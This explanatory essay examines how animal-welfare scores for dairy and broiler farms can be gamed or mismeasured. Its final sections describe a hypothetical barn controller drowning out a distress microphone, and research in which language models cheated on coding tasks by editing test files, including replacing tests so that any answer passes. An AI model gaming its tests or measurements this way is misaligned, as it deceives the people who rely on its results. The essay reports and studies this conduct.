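*Time-Consuming, but Necessary*, a study of 51 English dairy farms, supports their explanation. One assessor spent two days on each farm and recorded 96 measures of the cows, which the researchers combined into a score using a statistical method instead of the protocol's formula. The best predictors of that score were the share of lame cows and ratings of how calm and how happy the herd seemed. Even these put only about half of the farms in the right quarter of the scale, compared with a quarter by guessing. The score captured just 17% of the variation between farms, so it was far from a complete measure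 of welfare. But if one quick measure could show how cows are doing overall, it should have predicted the score better than these did.

### Why lameness counts for so little

The formula can hide a serious problem, as it did in one Dutch herd where 48% of the cows were moderately lame, 29% were severely lame, and 57% had wounds or swellings. The herd scored 14 out of 100 for absence of injuries, 65 for absence of disease, and 52 for absence of pain from procedures such as dehorning, which combined to give a health score of 26. That is above 20, the level at which a low principle score starts to count against a herd, so the lameness had no effect on the herd's class.

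The formula gives the worst criterion the most weight, but health has three criteria and 20 measures, while feeding has two criteria and four measures, so each health measure is a small part of the total. In the Dutch herds, health scores mostly fell between 21 and 58, while feeding scores ranged from 7.5 to 100. A score that varies so little can rarely move a herd from one class to another. De Graaf and colleagues conclude that this effect was unintended and results from how many measures are grouped under each heading.

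The alarm levels for disease add to the problem, because once a herd is over the level for a disorder, a further increase does not lower its score. De Vries and colleagues give the example of udder infection, where the formula treated a herd with 5% of its cows affected the same as one with 27%.

A heavy weight on water might still be right. Cows that cannot drink enough suffer, and in one survey cited by de Vries and colleagues, welfare experts ranked competition for feed and water second among measures of dairy cow welfare, but ranked lameness first. De Graaf and colleagues found no study testing whether the number and cleanliness of drinkers show how thirsty cows are. Weather and diet affect how much a cow needs to drink, and a timid cow may go thirsty beside a full trough. Blood tests can detect dehydration but are too invasive for a routine visit.

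### The 2023 repair

Members of the network that maintains the protocol have since rewritten two of its criteria. Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows*, replaced the yes-or-no questions about drinkers with a calculation. It counts each bowl as 60 cm of trough, or 30 cm if the water runs too slowly, adds the length of any troughs and divides by the number of cows. If the cows can reach at least two drinkers, the score is then:

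*availability = 15 × cm per cow, when there are fewer than 4 cm per cow*

*availability = 60 + 20 × (cm per cow − 4), up to a maximum of 100, when there are 4 cm or more*

*thirst score = availability ÷ average dirtiness*

A clean drinker scores 1 for dirtiness, a partly dirty one 2 and a dirty one 3. Seven bowls for 100 cows provide 4.2 cm per cow, which gives an availability score of 64. Twelve bowls provide 7.2 cm per cow, which gives the maximum score of 100. If one of the twelve is dirty and the rest are clean, the average dirtiness is 1.17.

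| Drinkers for 100 cows | Original thirst score | Revised thirst score |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bowls, all clean | 60 | 64 |
| Twelve bowls, one dirty | 32 | 86 |
| Eleven bowls, all clean | 100 | 100 |

The farm with twelve bowls now scores higher than the farm with seven, as it should, but it can still gain 14 points by removing the dirty bowl. Removing a dirty bowl raises the score even on a farm that is short of water. Seven bowls with one dirty score 50, and the six clean bowls alone score 54.

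Most farmers would clean the bowl instead. Under the revised formula, an hour or two of scrubbing would raise the score of a farm with twelve dirty bowls from 33 to 100. But the bowls need to be clean only when the assessor looks at them, so a farm that cleans them every day gets the same score as one that cleaned them just that morning.

For disease, Lardy and colleagues removed the alarm levels. They asked nine welfare scientists how bad various rates of each disorder would be, fitted a smooth curve to the answers and based the criterion score on the herd's three worst disorders. The original formula gave a herd 64.5 for absence of disease if half the cows had mastitis and the herd had no other disorder. The new formula limits a herd to 30 if it scores 0 for any disorder.

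Lardy and colleagues then tested both versions more systematically than the earlier studies had. They changed each measure by a fifth of its range, from hundreds of different starting points, and calculated the average effect on the herd's class:

| Measure | Influence in the original | Influence after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness of drinkers | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Number of water bowls | 0.25 | Below 0.01 |
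| Signs of udder infection | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Severely lame cows | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The repair almost eliminated the influence of the number of bowls and doubled that of udder infection. But it also made the cleanliness of the drinkers more influential and severe lameness less so. The figure for cleanliness is somewhat inflated because the test treated drinkers as either clean or not, so every change covered the entire range. Severe lameness lost influence as a side effect of the new disease score. Herds now score lower for disease, and the formula gives the most weight to the lowest criterion, so injuries such as lameness count for less.

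The repair was meant to bring the ratings closer to expert opinion, but there is little evidence that it did. On 44 Austrian and Danish farms, the new version matched the judgement of four scientists slightly better than the old one, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance. On 60 Dutch farms, the two versions matched local vets' opinions equally well. Neither comparison included an independent measure of how the cows were doing.

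### What farms did after an assessment

Two studies followed farms that scored poorly, received advice and were then visited again. In both, the farmers made changes that probably helped the animals, and the scores for water or feeding rose more clearly than those for health.

Van Eerdenburg and colleagues worked with about 60 Dutch farms, which they visited twice a year and advised after each visit. They scored the farms with their own shorter version of the protocol, in which one dirty drinker does less damage. Average scores in the same month two years apart were:

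| Principle | April 2013 | April 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 37 | 64 |
| Housing | 53 | 60 |
| Health | 43 | 42 |
| Behaviour | 26 | 40 |

The number of "enhanced" farms rose from 6 to 38, and all 23 farms that had been "not classified" moved up. More than half of the total gain in points came from feeding, while the health score, which includes lameness, wounds and disease, did not improve.

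Van Eerdenburg and colleagues conclude that their advice improved welfare, and the gains in housing and behaviour support that conclusion. Farms that moved up a class had also made about seven more improvements than farms that stayed in the same class. However, the study had no comparison group of farms without advice, and a buyer who saw only the classes would probably assume that the cows had become healthier.

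The second study, *Simplified Internal Audits of the Welfare Quality Protocol in Dairy Farms* (2025), involved a real reward. It followed seven Portuguese farms that wanted the Welfair certificate, which requires a rating of at least "enhanced". A consultant checked each farm and recommended changes, and a certification company did the official audit an average of 52 days later.

Two of the farms added water points and cleaned their troughs more often, and both got the top audit score for water. Four raised their score for disbudding, the removal of a calf's horn buds, by giving better pain relief or otherwise changing the procedure. Lameness, skin damage and body condition showed no consistent improvement. Six of the seven farms got the certificate, and the seventh had only nine days between its two visits.

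An honest farmer with a few weeks to prepare would do this. A farmer can install a water bowl in an afternoon, but sore feet may take months to heal and may require a new floor. Cows with more clean water are better off, so the reward did some good. The study includes a warning that farms may keep up their improvements only until the audit, but there were no follow-up visits to check.

### Removing the sign

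Cleaning a drinker changes the cows' surroundings. A farm can also change the cows themselves, or what they are able to do, so that a sign of poor welfare cannot appear.

Tying up every cow could improve a farm's score on the protocol's "expression of social behaviours" criterion, because the assessor counts aggression: head butts, fights, chases and cows driving one another away. Tied cows can still butt a neighbour, but they cannot chase each other or fight properly. The designers dealt with this by penalising tethering under a different criterion, ease of movement. When de Graaf and colleagues set ease of movement to the worst value they had observed, 27% of herds dropped a class.

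Tethering also hides lameness, which assessors normally judge by watching a cow walk. Under Welfare Quality, assessors check tied cows that are rarely released for other signs, such as repeatedly resting one foot or shifting weight. A cow with any one of these signs counts as severely lame. The walking test also has a milder grade, so the substitute test is stricter in that respect.

If a welfare score counted only wounds on adult cows, dehorning would raise it, because cows without horns cannot gore one another and the pain of the procedure is over long before the assessor arrives. Dehorning is also common: only 5% of the 491 herds in the study by de Graaf and colleagues had left the horns alone. The protocol therefore scores the procedure itself. A farm gets full points for leaving the horns alone and loses points according to the method it uses and whether it gives an anaesthetic and pain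 relief. A farm that breeds cows that never grow horns would also get full points, which is reasonable, since no calf would have to go through the procedure. Tail docking has a similar score, and a missing teat counts as a wound, so losing a body part does not improve a cow's record.

In the original formula, the method of dehorning influenced the health score more than any other measure Lardy and colleagues tested, slightly more than lameness. That may be why the Portuguese farmers were willing to change their method. The score led them to make dehorning less painful, but none of them stopped removing horns.

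Assessors do not see the procedure, so they ask the farmer about it, and in Portugal the scores for pain relief depended on the answers. The study found no sign of false answers, but its methods could not have detected them. Farmers also supply the number of cows that died, had difficult births or could not stand up. In Norway, farmers gave some of these figures from memory. On the 51 English farms, the illness records were too poor for the researchers to use.

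A farm can also improve its score by removing sick animals. The lameness score is the share of the cows present that are lame. If a farmer with 100 cows, ten of them severely lame, sends five of the ten to slaughter, the rate falls from 10% to 5.3%, even though the floors that lamed them haven't changed. This would not show up in the protocol's death rate, which counts only cows that die, are put down or need emergency slaughter on the farm, not those sent for routine slaughter. In Norway, Barry and colleagues also excluded sick and newly calved cows from the sample, so moving a lame cow to the sick pen could have the same effect.

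Slaughtering lame cows ends their pain, and a farmer may have good reasons for it. The original formula gives farmers little incentive to do it for a better rating, because lameness hardly affects a herd's class. A milk buyer who paid directly for low lameness would create a much stronger incentive, and would need to know how many cows had left each herd and why.

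## What happened when chicken farms could earn denser stocking with good results?

A milk buyer's bonus for low lameness is hypothetical, but chicken farms in the European Union (EU) can already earn denser stocking with a low death rate. *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007), which countries had to apply by June 2010, limits the live weight of broilers a farm may keep per square metre of floor. Countries may let farms exceed the basic limit of 33 kg in two steps, and the second step requires a low death rate. The directive does not cover free-range or organic birds, or farms with fewer than 500 chickens.

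| Maximum per square metre | Number of 2.6 kg birds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 33 kg | 12.7 | Basic rules for all farms |
| 39 kg | 15.0 | The farm also notifies the authority, documents its equipment and keeps heat, humidity and gases within limits |
| 42 kg | 16.2 | The farm also has a clean inspection record, follows a guide to good practice and keeps mortality low |

A farm that moves from 33 to 42 kg can sell 27% more chicken from the same building.

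The conditions for 39 kg concern the house. For example, ammonia at the height of the chickens' heads may not exceed 20 parts per million, and when the outside temperature is over 30 °C, the house may be at most 3 °C warmer. The idea came from a scientific committee that reported in 2000. According to the directive's preamble, which the Animal Legal & Historical Center reproduces, the committee found that a good indoor climate reduces the harm done by crowding and that fast-growing breeds did not have satisfactory welfare. But the directive sets no limit on growth rate and only calls for a Commission report on breeding, so a farm can reach 42 kg with the fastest-growing birds on the market.

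### Counting the dead

The mortality limit for the highest density is in an annex to the directive, *Criteria for the use of increased stocking density*:

*mortality limit = 1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days*

A flock slaughtered at 42 days has to keep mortality below 3.52%, and one slaughtered at 35 days below 3.1%. At least seven flocks in a row from the same house must meet the limit, which takes most of a year. The authority can make an exception if the farmer shows that the extra deaths were unusual or had causes beyond the farmer's control.

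The farmer calculates the mortality figure by dividing each day's deaths by the number of birds in the house that day, then adding up the daily rates. This method matters because most farms thin their flocks, sending some birds to slaughter early to make room for the rest. Suppose a farmer places 10,000 chicks and 200 die before thinning. The farmer then sends 2,800 birds to slaughter, and 140 of the remaining 7,000 die before the end. Dividing all 340 deaths by the original 10,000 chicks gives 3.4%, which would pass at 42 days. The directive's method divides the later deaths by the smaller flock, so the figure is about 4.0%, which fails.

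Farmers Weekly's *Getting it right with mortality* reported that some British producers had overlooked this calculation and that producers could face random checks on which figure they had reported. A farmer could honestly confuse the two figures, but the simpler one never makes a flock look worse than the other.

Farmers count the dead birds, calculate the rate and send it to the slaughterhouse with the flock. An official vet there supervises the recording of the figures. A farmer who wanted to hide many deaths would have to explain why so few of the hatchery's chicks had reached the slaughterhouse. An outsider would find it harder to check whether birds died before or after thinning, though in the example above a death after thinning adds about 40% more to the rate than one before.

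When staff kill a sick or injured bird, that also counts as a death. A farmer close to the limit therefore has a reason to keep a suffering bird alive until slaughter, although the formula alone is no evidence that farmers do this. Not counting these birds would probably be worse, because a farmer could then keep deaths off the record by killing sick birds before they died naturally.

### Crowding in 29,542 Dutch flocks

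Low mortality can justify keeping more birds only if it shows whether they are coping with the crowding, and a large Dutch study suggests that it doesn't. In *Higher placement stocking density is associated with increased antibiotic use*, Slegers, Matthijs and colleagues (2026) combined records on 29,542 flocks of fast-growing broilers raised on 499 farms between 2017 and 2021. They compared flocks by the number of chicks per square metre at the start, because later events can't change that number.

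| Outcome | Difference for each extra chick per square metre |
|---|---|
| Antibiotic treatment in the first week | No clear difference |
| Antibiotic treatment after the first week | 8% higher odds |
| Foot-lesion score at slaughter | 9% higher |
| Mortality until thinning | No difference |

An 8% rise in the odds is small for any one flock. If a flock had a 25% chance of needing antibiotics after the first week, one more chick per square metre would raise it to about 26.5%. But under the model, a farm placing 15 chicks per square metre instead of 21 would have 37% lower odds of later treatment and 40% lower foot-lesion scores.

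Both results have plausible explanations. More birds make the litter wetter, and wet litter burns the skin of their feet. Disease also spreads more easily among crowded birds. Chicks take up little room in their first week, so crowding should not affect their need for antibiotics then, and in the data it did not. This makes it less likely that densely stocked farms simply use more antibiotics in general.

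The study cannot prove that crowding caused the differences, since farms that stock densely may differ in other ways. Several earlier field studies and experiments found more foot lesions at higher densities, but others found no difference.

The Dutch records also show how farms respond to a limit on weight:

| Times the farm thinned the flock | Typical chicks per square metre at the start | Typical final density |
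|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 39.5 kg |
| Once | 20.9 | 39.2 kg |
| Twice | 22.6 | 39.0 kg |

All three groups finished at nearly the same weight per square metre, but the farms that thinned twice had started with 36% more chicks than those that did not thin. This is legal because the limit applies to the weight in the house at any one time. A house thinned twice can reach that limit three times, and the final density does not show this.

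### Does low mortality show that a farm can handle more birds?

Slegers and colleagues explain why total mortality may not reflect the effects of crowding. Almost a third of deaths occur in the first week and depend largely on the quality of the chicks. In an earlier experiment, infections killed more birds at 41.5 kg per square metre than at 31 kg, but infections caused only 11% of deaths during the period studied. An increase in such a small share barely changes the total. Antibiotics may also have prevented some deaths in the crowded Dutch flocks, which would keep mortality low even if more birds fell ill.

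The mortality result has limitations. It covers only the period before the first thinning, typically at 32 to 34 days, so it misses deaths in the last week or so. Only 10,861 of the 26,792 thinned flocks had a usable figure. The directive also reserved the highest density for farms with few deaths. If those farms are better at keeping birds alive, their skill could hide some of the harm from crowding. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between farms but did not adjust for their past mortality. However, earlier studies also generally found no link between density and total mortality.

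Supporters of the mortality rule can reply that it is meant to identify skilled farmers. Marian Dawkins and two colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2004 that housing conditions affect chickens' welfare more than stocking density does. If they are right, chickens may fare better at 42 kg per square metre under a farmer who has kept deaths low in seven flocks than at 33 kg under a careless one.

The Dutch figures partly support this. Going from 39 to 42 kg per square metre adds about one bird in that space, which raises foot-lesion scores by roughly 10%. Season made a bigger difference, with scores about 25% lower in flocks hatched in spring than in winter. A farm that keeps its litter dry could easily offset the effect of one extra bird.

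But a skilled farm's birds could still have healthier feet at 39 kg than at 42 kg. A low death rate may help an authority choose which farms to trust with more birds, though it depends on the hatchery as well as the farmer. It is much less useful for showing how the extra birds affect the flock. That requires a measure that responds to crowding, and foot lesions appear to be one.

### Scoring feet at the slaughterhouse

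The European Commission (2005) proposed a directive that would monitor welfare by examining carcasses after slaughter. Under the final law, the official vet looks for signs such as unusual levels of contact dermatitis, the skin damage that wet litter causes. If the results suggest poor welfare, the vet informs the farmer and the authority. The Netherlands made foot scores an extra condition for stocking at 42 kg per square metre.

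Denmark began official foot scoring in 2002, using a three-point scale that Sweden had developed for conventional broilers. Scorers give a foot 0 for no lesion or a very minor one, 1 for a less severe lesion and 2 for a severe one. Oliveira, Lund and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-rater agreement of visual footpad dermatitis scoring in Danish broilers*, give the formula for a flock:

*flock score = 0.5 × number of feet scored 1 + 2 × number of feet scored 2*

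A flock's score for 100 feet can range from 0 to 200. Lund, Nielsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evaluation of the Danish footpad lesion surveillance* that flock scores have direct economic consequences for Danish farmers.

Oliveira and colleagues collected 1,799 feet from 18 flocks at one Danish slaughterhouse in autumn 2014, and two independent raters rescored them. The raters agreed well on all three grades. One rater's scores matched the slaughterhouse's well for grades 0 and 1, but poorly for grade 2 (severe lesions). In the published analysis, which covered 1,599 feet, the slaughterhouse had given too many 1s and too few 2s. Its highest flock score was 107, while the raters' highest was 163.

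Lund and colleagues compared the official scores with a laboratory examination that included cutting into the footpad. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on severe lesions was 0.31 for conventional birds and 0.05 for organic ones. They concluded that many severe lesions go unnoticed. The sample was again 1,799 feet from 18 flocks, apparently the same ones, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

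Three quarters of the severe lesions found in the laboratory could also be found by looking carefully at the outside of the foot, so most of what the slaughterhouse missed was probably visible. Lund and colleagues found that the errors varied from flock to flock, which they think may reflect differences between official scorers. They also describe the scoring criteria as complex and impractical. Nothing in either paper suggests that scorers were deliberately lenient.

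These errors matter because the formula gives a severe lesion four times the weight of a mild one. A sample of 100 feet, 40 with severe lesions and 30 with mild ones, should score 95. If the scorer records half of the severe lesions as mild, the score falls to 65, although the birds' feet are no better.

### The Dutch threshold of 80

That error could decide whether a Dutch farm must act. Dutch scores also run from 0 to 200, and a farm must make improvements if a house averages more than 80 over a year. If its scores stay high, it must reduce its stocking density. This rule gives the farmer a reason to look after the litter, which the mortality limit does not.

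Chance also affects a score based on a small sample. The European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of broilers on farm* (2023) gives 100 birds per flock as an example of a large enough sample. Suppose 40% of a flock's feet have severe lesions and the rest are sound, giving a true score of 80. If scorers checked one foot on each of 100 randomly chosen birds, the result would usually fall between 60 and 100. Averaging the scores of seven flocks would reduce this error to about 7 points either way, so an annual average is fairer to the farmer than a single score.

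Some houses repeatedly have high footpad lesion scores. *Predicting footpad lesion scores of Dutch broiler flocks using routinely collected data* (Slegers, Hostens and colleagues, 2025) used records from 592 houses to predict which flocks would score above 80. The previous flocks' scores were the best predictor, and humidity outside the house also helped. The model identified 74% of the flocks that went over the threshold, but wrongly flagged 40% of the others. Such a warning could usefully prompt a farmer to check the litter, but it is too inaccurate to base a penalty on.

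A farm could also lower its score by slaughtering its birds earlier. In the 2026 study, scores were about 10% higher in flocks slaughtered two days later. If age explains the difference, a farm expecting a score of 85 could get about 77 by slaughtering two days earlier. The birds would have less time to develop lesions, but the litter would be just as wet.

The researchers discarded every flock with a recorded score of 0, because the pattern of scores suggested the zeros were probably recording artefacts. If software turned an empty field into a zero, the record would look the same as that of a flock with perfect feet. The zeros are not evidence that anyone cheated, but they could affect penalties if the authority counted them. A house with five flocks at 95 and two false zeros would average 68, well below the threshold.

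### Camera scoring against three human assessors

Cameras can reduce sampling error by photographing nearly every bird. Van Staaveren, van Langeveld and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an automated system for at-slaughter assessment of footpad dermatitis*, tested ChickenCheck, a system from the German company CLK, at slaughterhouses in France and Poland. The French line handles 12,000 birds an hour. After the line separates the feet from the carcass, a camera photographs them against a blue plate. Software measures the percentage of each footpad that is discoloured and converts it into one of four grades.

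Three experienced assessors graded the same photographs. In a training set of 100 feet, most of them clear examples, all three gave the same grade for 80%. In the main test of 1,000 feet, which included more borderline lesions, all three agreed on only 34%. The camera matched the middle of their three grades for 78% of the feet, with a kappa of 0.70.

The assessors agreed much more on the size of a lesion than on its grade. When they drew around the lesions on 200 feet, their outlines agreed closely, and the average size they outlined accounted for 93% of the variation in the camera's measurements. Much of the disagreement over grades therefore came from where each person put the boundary between grades. They had only reference pictures, without written definitions.

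A camera system applies the same thresholds to every foot, but people choose those thresholds. CLK keeps ChickenCheck's thresholds confidential. *Footpad Monitoring*, which tested the company's system for turkeys, explains that the thresholds in that system can be freely set. If a slaughterhouse raised the threshold for a severe lesion from 20% to 25% of the footpad, a foot with a 22% lesion would get a better grade without any change in the bird. Reporting the percentage of the footpad affected would avoid this problem, and van Staaveren and colleagues suggest that it may give a more accurate picture.

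The study has several other limits. One of its authors works for CLK, and the company selected the training images. The test set contained roughly equal numbers of each grade, unlike a real flock, and van Staaveren and colleagues could not calculate flock scores. Neither the camera nor the assessors could judge the depth of a lesion from a photograph. After the study, CLK changed how the software measures the right footpad, so the results describe an earlier version.

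Cameras also miss some feet. In a French experiment reported in *Positive Effects of Elevated Platforms and Straw Bales*, a different camera system examined only 75% to 95% of the footpads in each batch, partly because some feet were badly positioned. That is still far more feet than a sample of 100, and the gaps matter little unless the missed feet are in unusually good or bad condition.

### Did Dutch chickens' feet improve?

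Dutch foot-lesion scores fell by a third between 2017 and 2021, after adjustment for density, season, slaughter age and thinning. The other two indicators in the 2026 study changed much less:

| Year, compared with 2017 | Foot-lesion score | Odds of antibiotics after the first week | Mortality until thinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −8% | +14% | +2% |
| 2019 | +6% | +11% | −4% |
| 2020 | −14% | +1% | −5% |
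| 2021 | −33% | −14% | −2% |

The birds' feet may really have improved. Farms had a reason to keep their litter drier, which would help the feet more than it would reduce deaths. The lower odds of antibiotic treatment in 2021 fit this explanation, but the odds of treatment in the first week were 24% higher than in 2017, so the flocks were not healthier in every way.

A change in scoring could also have lowered the figures. Some Dutch slaughterhouses use cameras, and the analysis did not adjust for the slaughterhouse or the scoring method. If a slaughterhouse replaced a human scorer with a camera that gave the same birds lower scores, its farms would appear to improve even if nothing on them had changed. Slegers and colleagues were studying density, and they warn against treating differences between years as causal.

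The trend alone therefore can't show how much the birds benefited. To find out, someone would have to score feet from each year by the same method. If slaughterhouses kept their photographs, one version of the software could regrade them all, although it would still miss the depth of the lesions.

### The rules due in December 2026

The Netherlands is changing its density rules. Nieuwe Oogst's *Nederland past regels voor bezettingsdichtheid vleeskuikens aan* (2026) reports that the European Commission found that Dutch practice on maximum broiler density did not comply with EU law. The agriculture ministry wants the amended rules to apply from 1 January 2027.

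The Commission has also promised new EU legislation on laying hens and broilers by the end of 2026, according to Goodlede's *EU Cage-Free Farming Legislation Moves Closer to Reality*. By 5 December it had not published the proposal. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) gives 9 December as the expected date and describes a leaked draft that could still change. Under the draft, existing egg farms would have 12 years to stop using cages, or until 2040 if the law came into force in 2028. Hatcheries would have to stop routinely killing male chicks, with most given five years to do so, and imported poultry products would have to meet comparable welfare standards.

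The Commission is also under legal pressure. In November, the EU's top court ordered it to set a timetable for its plans on cages, according to Euronews' *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?* (2026). A citizens' campaign that had gathered nearly 1.4 million signatures against caged farming brought the case.

A cage ban is a minimum welfare standard that an inspector can check by walking into the building. FarmingUK's account of the draft mentions no similar minimum for broilers' space, and no use of mortality or foot lesions to decide how many birds a farm may keep. The full proposal may still cover both. If it continues to reward low mortality with denser stocking, the Dutch results are a good reason to require healthy feet as well.

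## Do learning systems game measurements they can influence?

A program that controls a barn could learn to improve a welfare figure, such as a death rate or a foot score, without helping the animals. Unlike the farmers who work under Europe's density rules, it would not know what the figure is for. It would not need to intend any deception, because its training makes it repeat whatever improved the figure before.

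### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives readings, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. Actions that led to high rewards become more likely the next time the readings are similar.

Zheng (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ventilation System Control in Pig Buildings*, trained a program this way to run the fan in a simulated room of 58 pigs. Every five minutes the program receives the time, the strength of the sunlight and the temperatures indoors and outdoors, and it chooses one of four fan speeds. The reward is:

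*reward = −10 × fan power in kilowatts − degrees outside the range 15–23 °C*

A neural network estimates how much reward each speed will bring in the long run. At first the program chooses speeds at random. Later it usually takes the speed with the highest estimate, but still tries a random one 10% of the time. After each choice, the training procedure moves the estimates towards the rewards that followed. Zheng's program trained on 400 simulated periods of 48 hours, which would take more than two years in a real barn.

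The number 10 in the formula sets how heavily electricity use counts against comfort. At full speed the fan uses 0.54 kilowatts, so five minutes at that speed lowers the program's reward as much as five minutes at 5.4 °C above the range. A reward due in six hours counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward due in a day counts about 6% as much.

On two summer test days, the simulated room was outside the comfortable range 8% of the time, compared with 57% under a simple thermostat rule, and the fan used 7% less power. But the reward left out humidity and ammonia, so the program was not penalized for letting either build up. In winter it ran the fan at the lowest speed most of the time. It could not switch the fan off, so the lowest speed set a minimum level of protection for welfare.

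### A controller with a microphone

Zheng's reward contains no measurement of the pigs. Suppose instead that a broiler house has a microphone that counts distress calls, and that a program chooses the fan settings. Its reward is the average bird's daily growth minus a penalty for detected distress:

*reward = grams gained per day − 0.5 × distress calls detected per hour*

In this invented example, the microphone detects 90% of the birds' calls under the usual setting. A second setting keeps the birds more comfortable, which halves their calls, but they grow 2 grams less. A third runs a loud fan beside the microphone, which doesn't help the birds but drowns out most of their calls.

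| Setting | Growth | Actual calls | Detected calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60 g | 40 | 36 | 42 |
| More comfortable | 58 g | 20 | 18 | 49 |
| Loud fan by the microphone | 60 g | 40 | 12 | 54 |

The program keeps an estimate of the reward for each setting, and all three start at 42. When it tries the loud fan by chance, it gets 54 and moves that setting's estimate a tenth of the way towards that figure, to 43.2. It then chooses the loud fan more often, and the estimate climbs towards 54. The estimate for the comfortable setting cannot rise above 49. The program has no information about how microphones work or what the calls mean. In its records, the loud fan is the setting with the least distress and full growth.

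A larger penalty for distress would make this worse. With a penalty of 2 points per detected call instead of 0.5, the loud fan would outscore the comfortable setting by 14 points instead of 5. A better microphone would help. If it detected more than 55% of the calls over the noise, the comfortable setting would score higher under the original penalty.

Light and crowding could affect a camera in a similar way. In dim light, a camera may miss an open beak or a limp. Birds standing close together can hide one another. *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare* notes that chickens in a cold part of a house gather for warmth, so a controller can influence where they stand. These are inferences from how cameras and microphones work, not findings from barns, and the size of any effect would depend on the instrument.

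Dimming is especially hard to judge because, if a camera then records less pecking, the birds may be calmer or the camera may be missing more of it. Slides published by the US Department of Energy (2020) propose a lighting system that could run into this problem, since it would use sensor data to adjust the light for growth, feed use and pecking at once. Conference slides from EAAP (2025), the European animal science federation, describe poultry lighting as still based mainly on assumptions, with the birds' own preferences largely unknown.

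Such errors could also build up over time. Maier and colleagues discuss "performativity", in which a model changes the environment that supplies its data, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. If engineers retrained the distress detector on recordings from the house with the loud fan, using the old detector's labels, the missed calls would enter the training data as examples of a calm flock.

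### What published barn controllers count

No barn controller is known to have gamed a welfare measurement, but the published controllers had little opportunity to do so. They include Zheng's program, Amiri's design for a cattle barn, a program for cooling a poultry house described by Sun (2025) in *Intelligent Control and Robotic for Precision Livestock Farming*, and one that sets the temperature for broilers, by Johansen, Jensen and colleagues, in *Broiler FCR Optimization using Norm Optimal Terminal Iterative Learning Control*.

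| Controller | What its reward or cost includes | How it represents welfare | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, pigs | Power use, temperature | Degrees outside a range | Simulation |
| Sun, poultry | Power use, temperature | Distance from a target temperature | Model of one barn |
| Amiri, cattle | Discomfort, energy, safety, conflict between devices, biological benefit | Discomfort calculated from the climate | Simulation |
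| Johansen and colleagues, broilers | Feed used per kilogram of chicken | Not at all | One flock of about 40,000 birds |

One of Sun's slides labels the reward "Chicken welfare & Cooling efficiency", although the formula includes no measurements of the chickens. Temperature is still reasonable to control, and keeping it comfortable can cost money. *Modeling and Optimal Control of Thermal Environment in Pig Houses* (2025) describes a controller that plans ahead using a model instead of learning from reward. In summer simulations, it kept the house comfortable 83% of the time, compared with 43% under a conventional rule, but used 13% more energy.

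Amiri's controller also plans with a model. Once a day, the results of a growth model can change which temperatures count as comfortable and how much weight the controller gives discomfort, so the same temperature may count as discomfort one day and not the next. This makes sense because cattle give off more heat as they grow, and the design gives comfort a higher priority when they produce the most heat. But it also lets a model of production change the standard for judging comfort.

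Simulation limits what these tests can show. Guo, Ham and colleagues, in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, note that most reinforcement learning for heating and ventilation has run in simulated buildings. A program can learn to drown out a microphone only if it trains with one that noise can drown out. Zheng simulated the heat in a room but no animal sensor, so the program could not have learned to manipulate one.

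Johansen and colleagues tested iterative learning control on live birds in a Danish broiler house in the summer of 2018. This method, which is related to reinforcement learning, adjusts the temperature schedule for each flock using data from earlier ones. The test flock needed 1.4% less feed per kilogram than the previous flock, or 5.9% less after adjustment to a standard weight, but one flock is too few to rule out chance. Johansen reports in a doctoral thesis that another version reduced the adjusted figure by 2.4% over two flocks.

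The program kept the house about half a degree cooler than before during parts of the first 15 days, and the operator noticed mild signs of cold stress. Simulations before the trial had given a similar result, with the best plan for saving feed holding back the birds' growth for more than a week and then maximising it. The program had no welfare score to game. Its objective was to reduce feed use, with no penalty for mild cold stress.

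An error in the data could have misled the system further. Johansen and colleagues' model of the flock wrongly predicted that temperature swings late in the birds' lives would save feed, when the swings would actually stress the birds and reduce their appetite. The researchers noticed the pattern before the trial and changed the calculation to use the last four measurements instead of only the final one.

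Heavy broilers use the automatic scales in the house less than light ones do, so the readings become unreliable after about day 15. The program therefore relied on weight at slaughter, which a temperature controller can change only by affecting the birds themselves. If the program had used the scales alone, a temperature setting that altered which birds stepped on them could have changed the score without changing the flock's weight.

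### AI models that cheat on their tests

Researchers have observed gaming in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers often train these models to write software by rewarding them when their code passes automated tests. In some training environments, the model can also change the tests.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this situation in *Countdown-Code*. A model has to combine several given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and is rewarded for passing a test in a second file, but it can edit both. The researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they know when a model has cheated.

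Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. One of them cheated on about 60% of problems by changing the target to match a sum it could do. This is like a farm system lowering its standard for good welfare until the flock meets it.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that had not cheated on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. The examples came from a stronger model that sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, so about 190 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%) contained cheating. Several models then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one cheated on 96% of problems. That model almost always replaced the test with one that accepted any answer, which is similar to a barn controller switching off its own distress alarm.

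As cheating increased, honest problem-solving got worse. The results differed between models, and one of the larger ones hardly cheated even after seeing the examples, so a model won't necessarily cheat when cheating is rewarded. But if a test accepts cheated answers, they can end up in the next model's training data and train it to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found much lower rates in well-known commercial models using software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited the scoring, GPT-4o did so in 0.9% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. Newer models have since replaced all four. Some models tried to change a task's constraints, especially in harder versions of the task.

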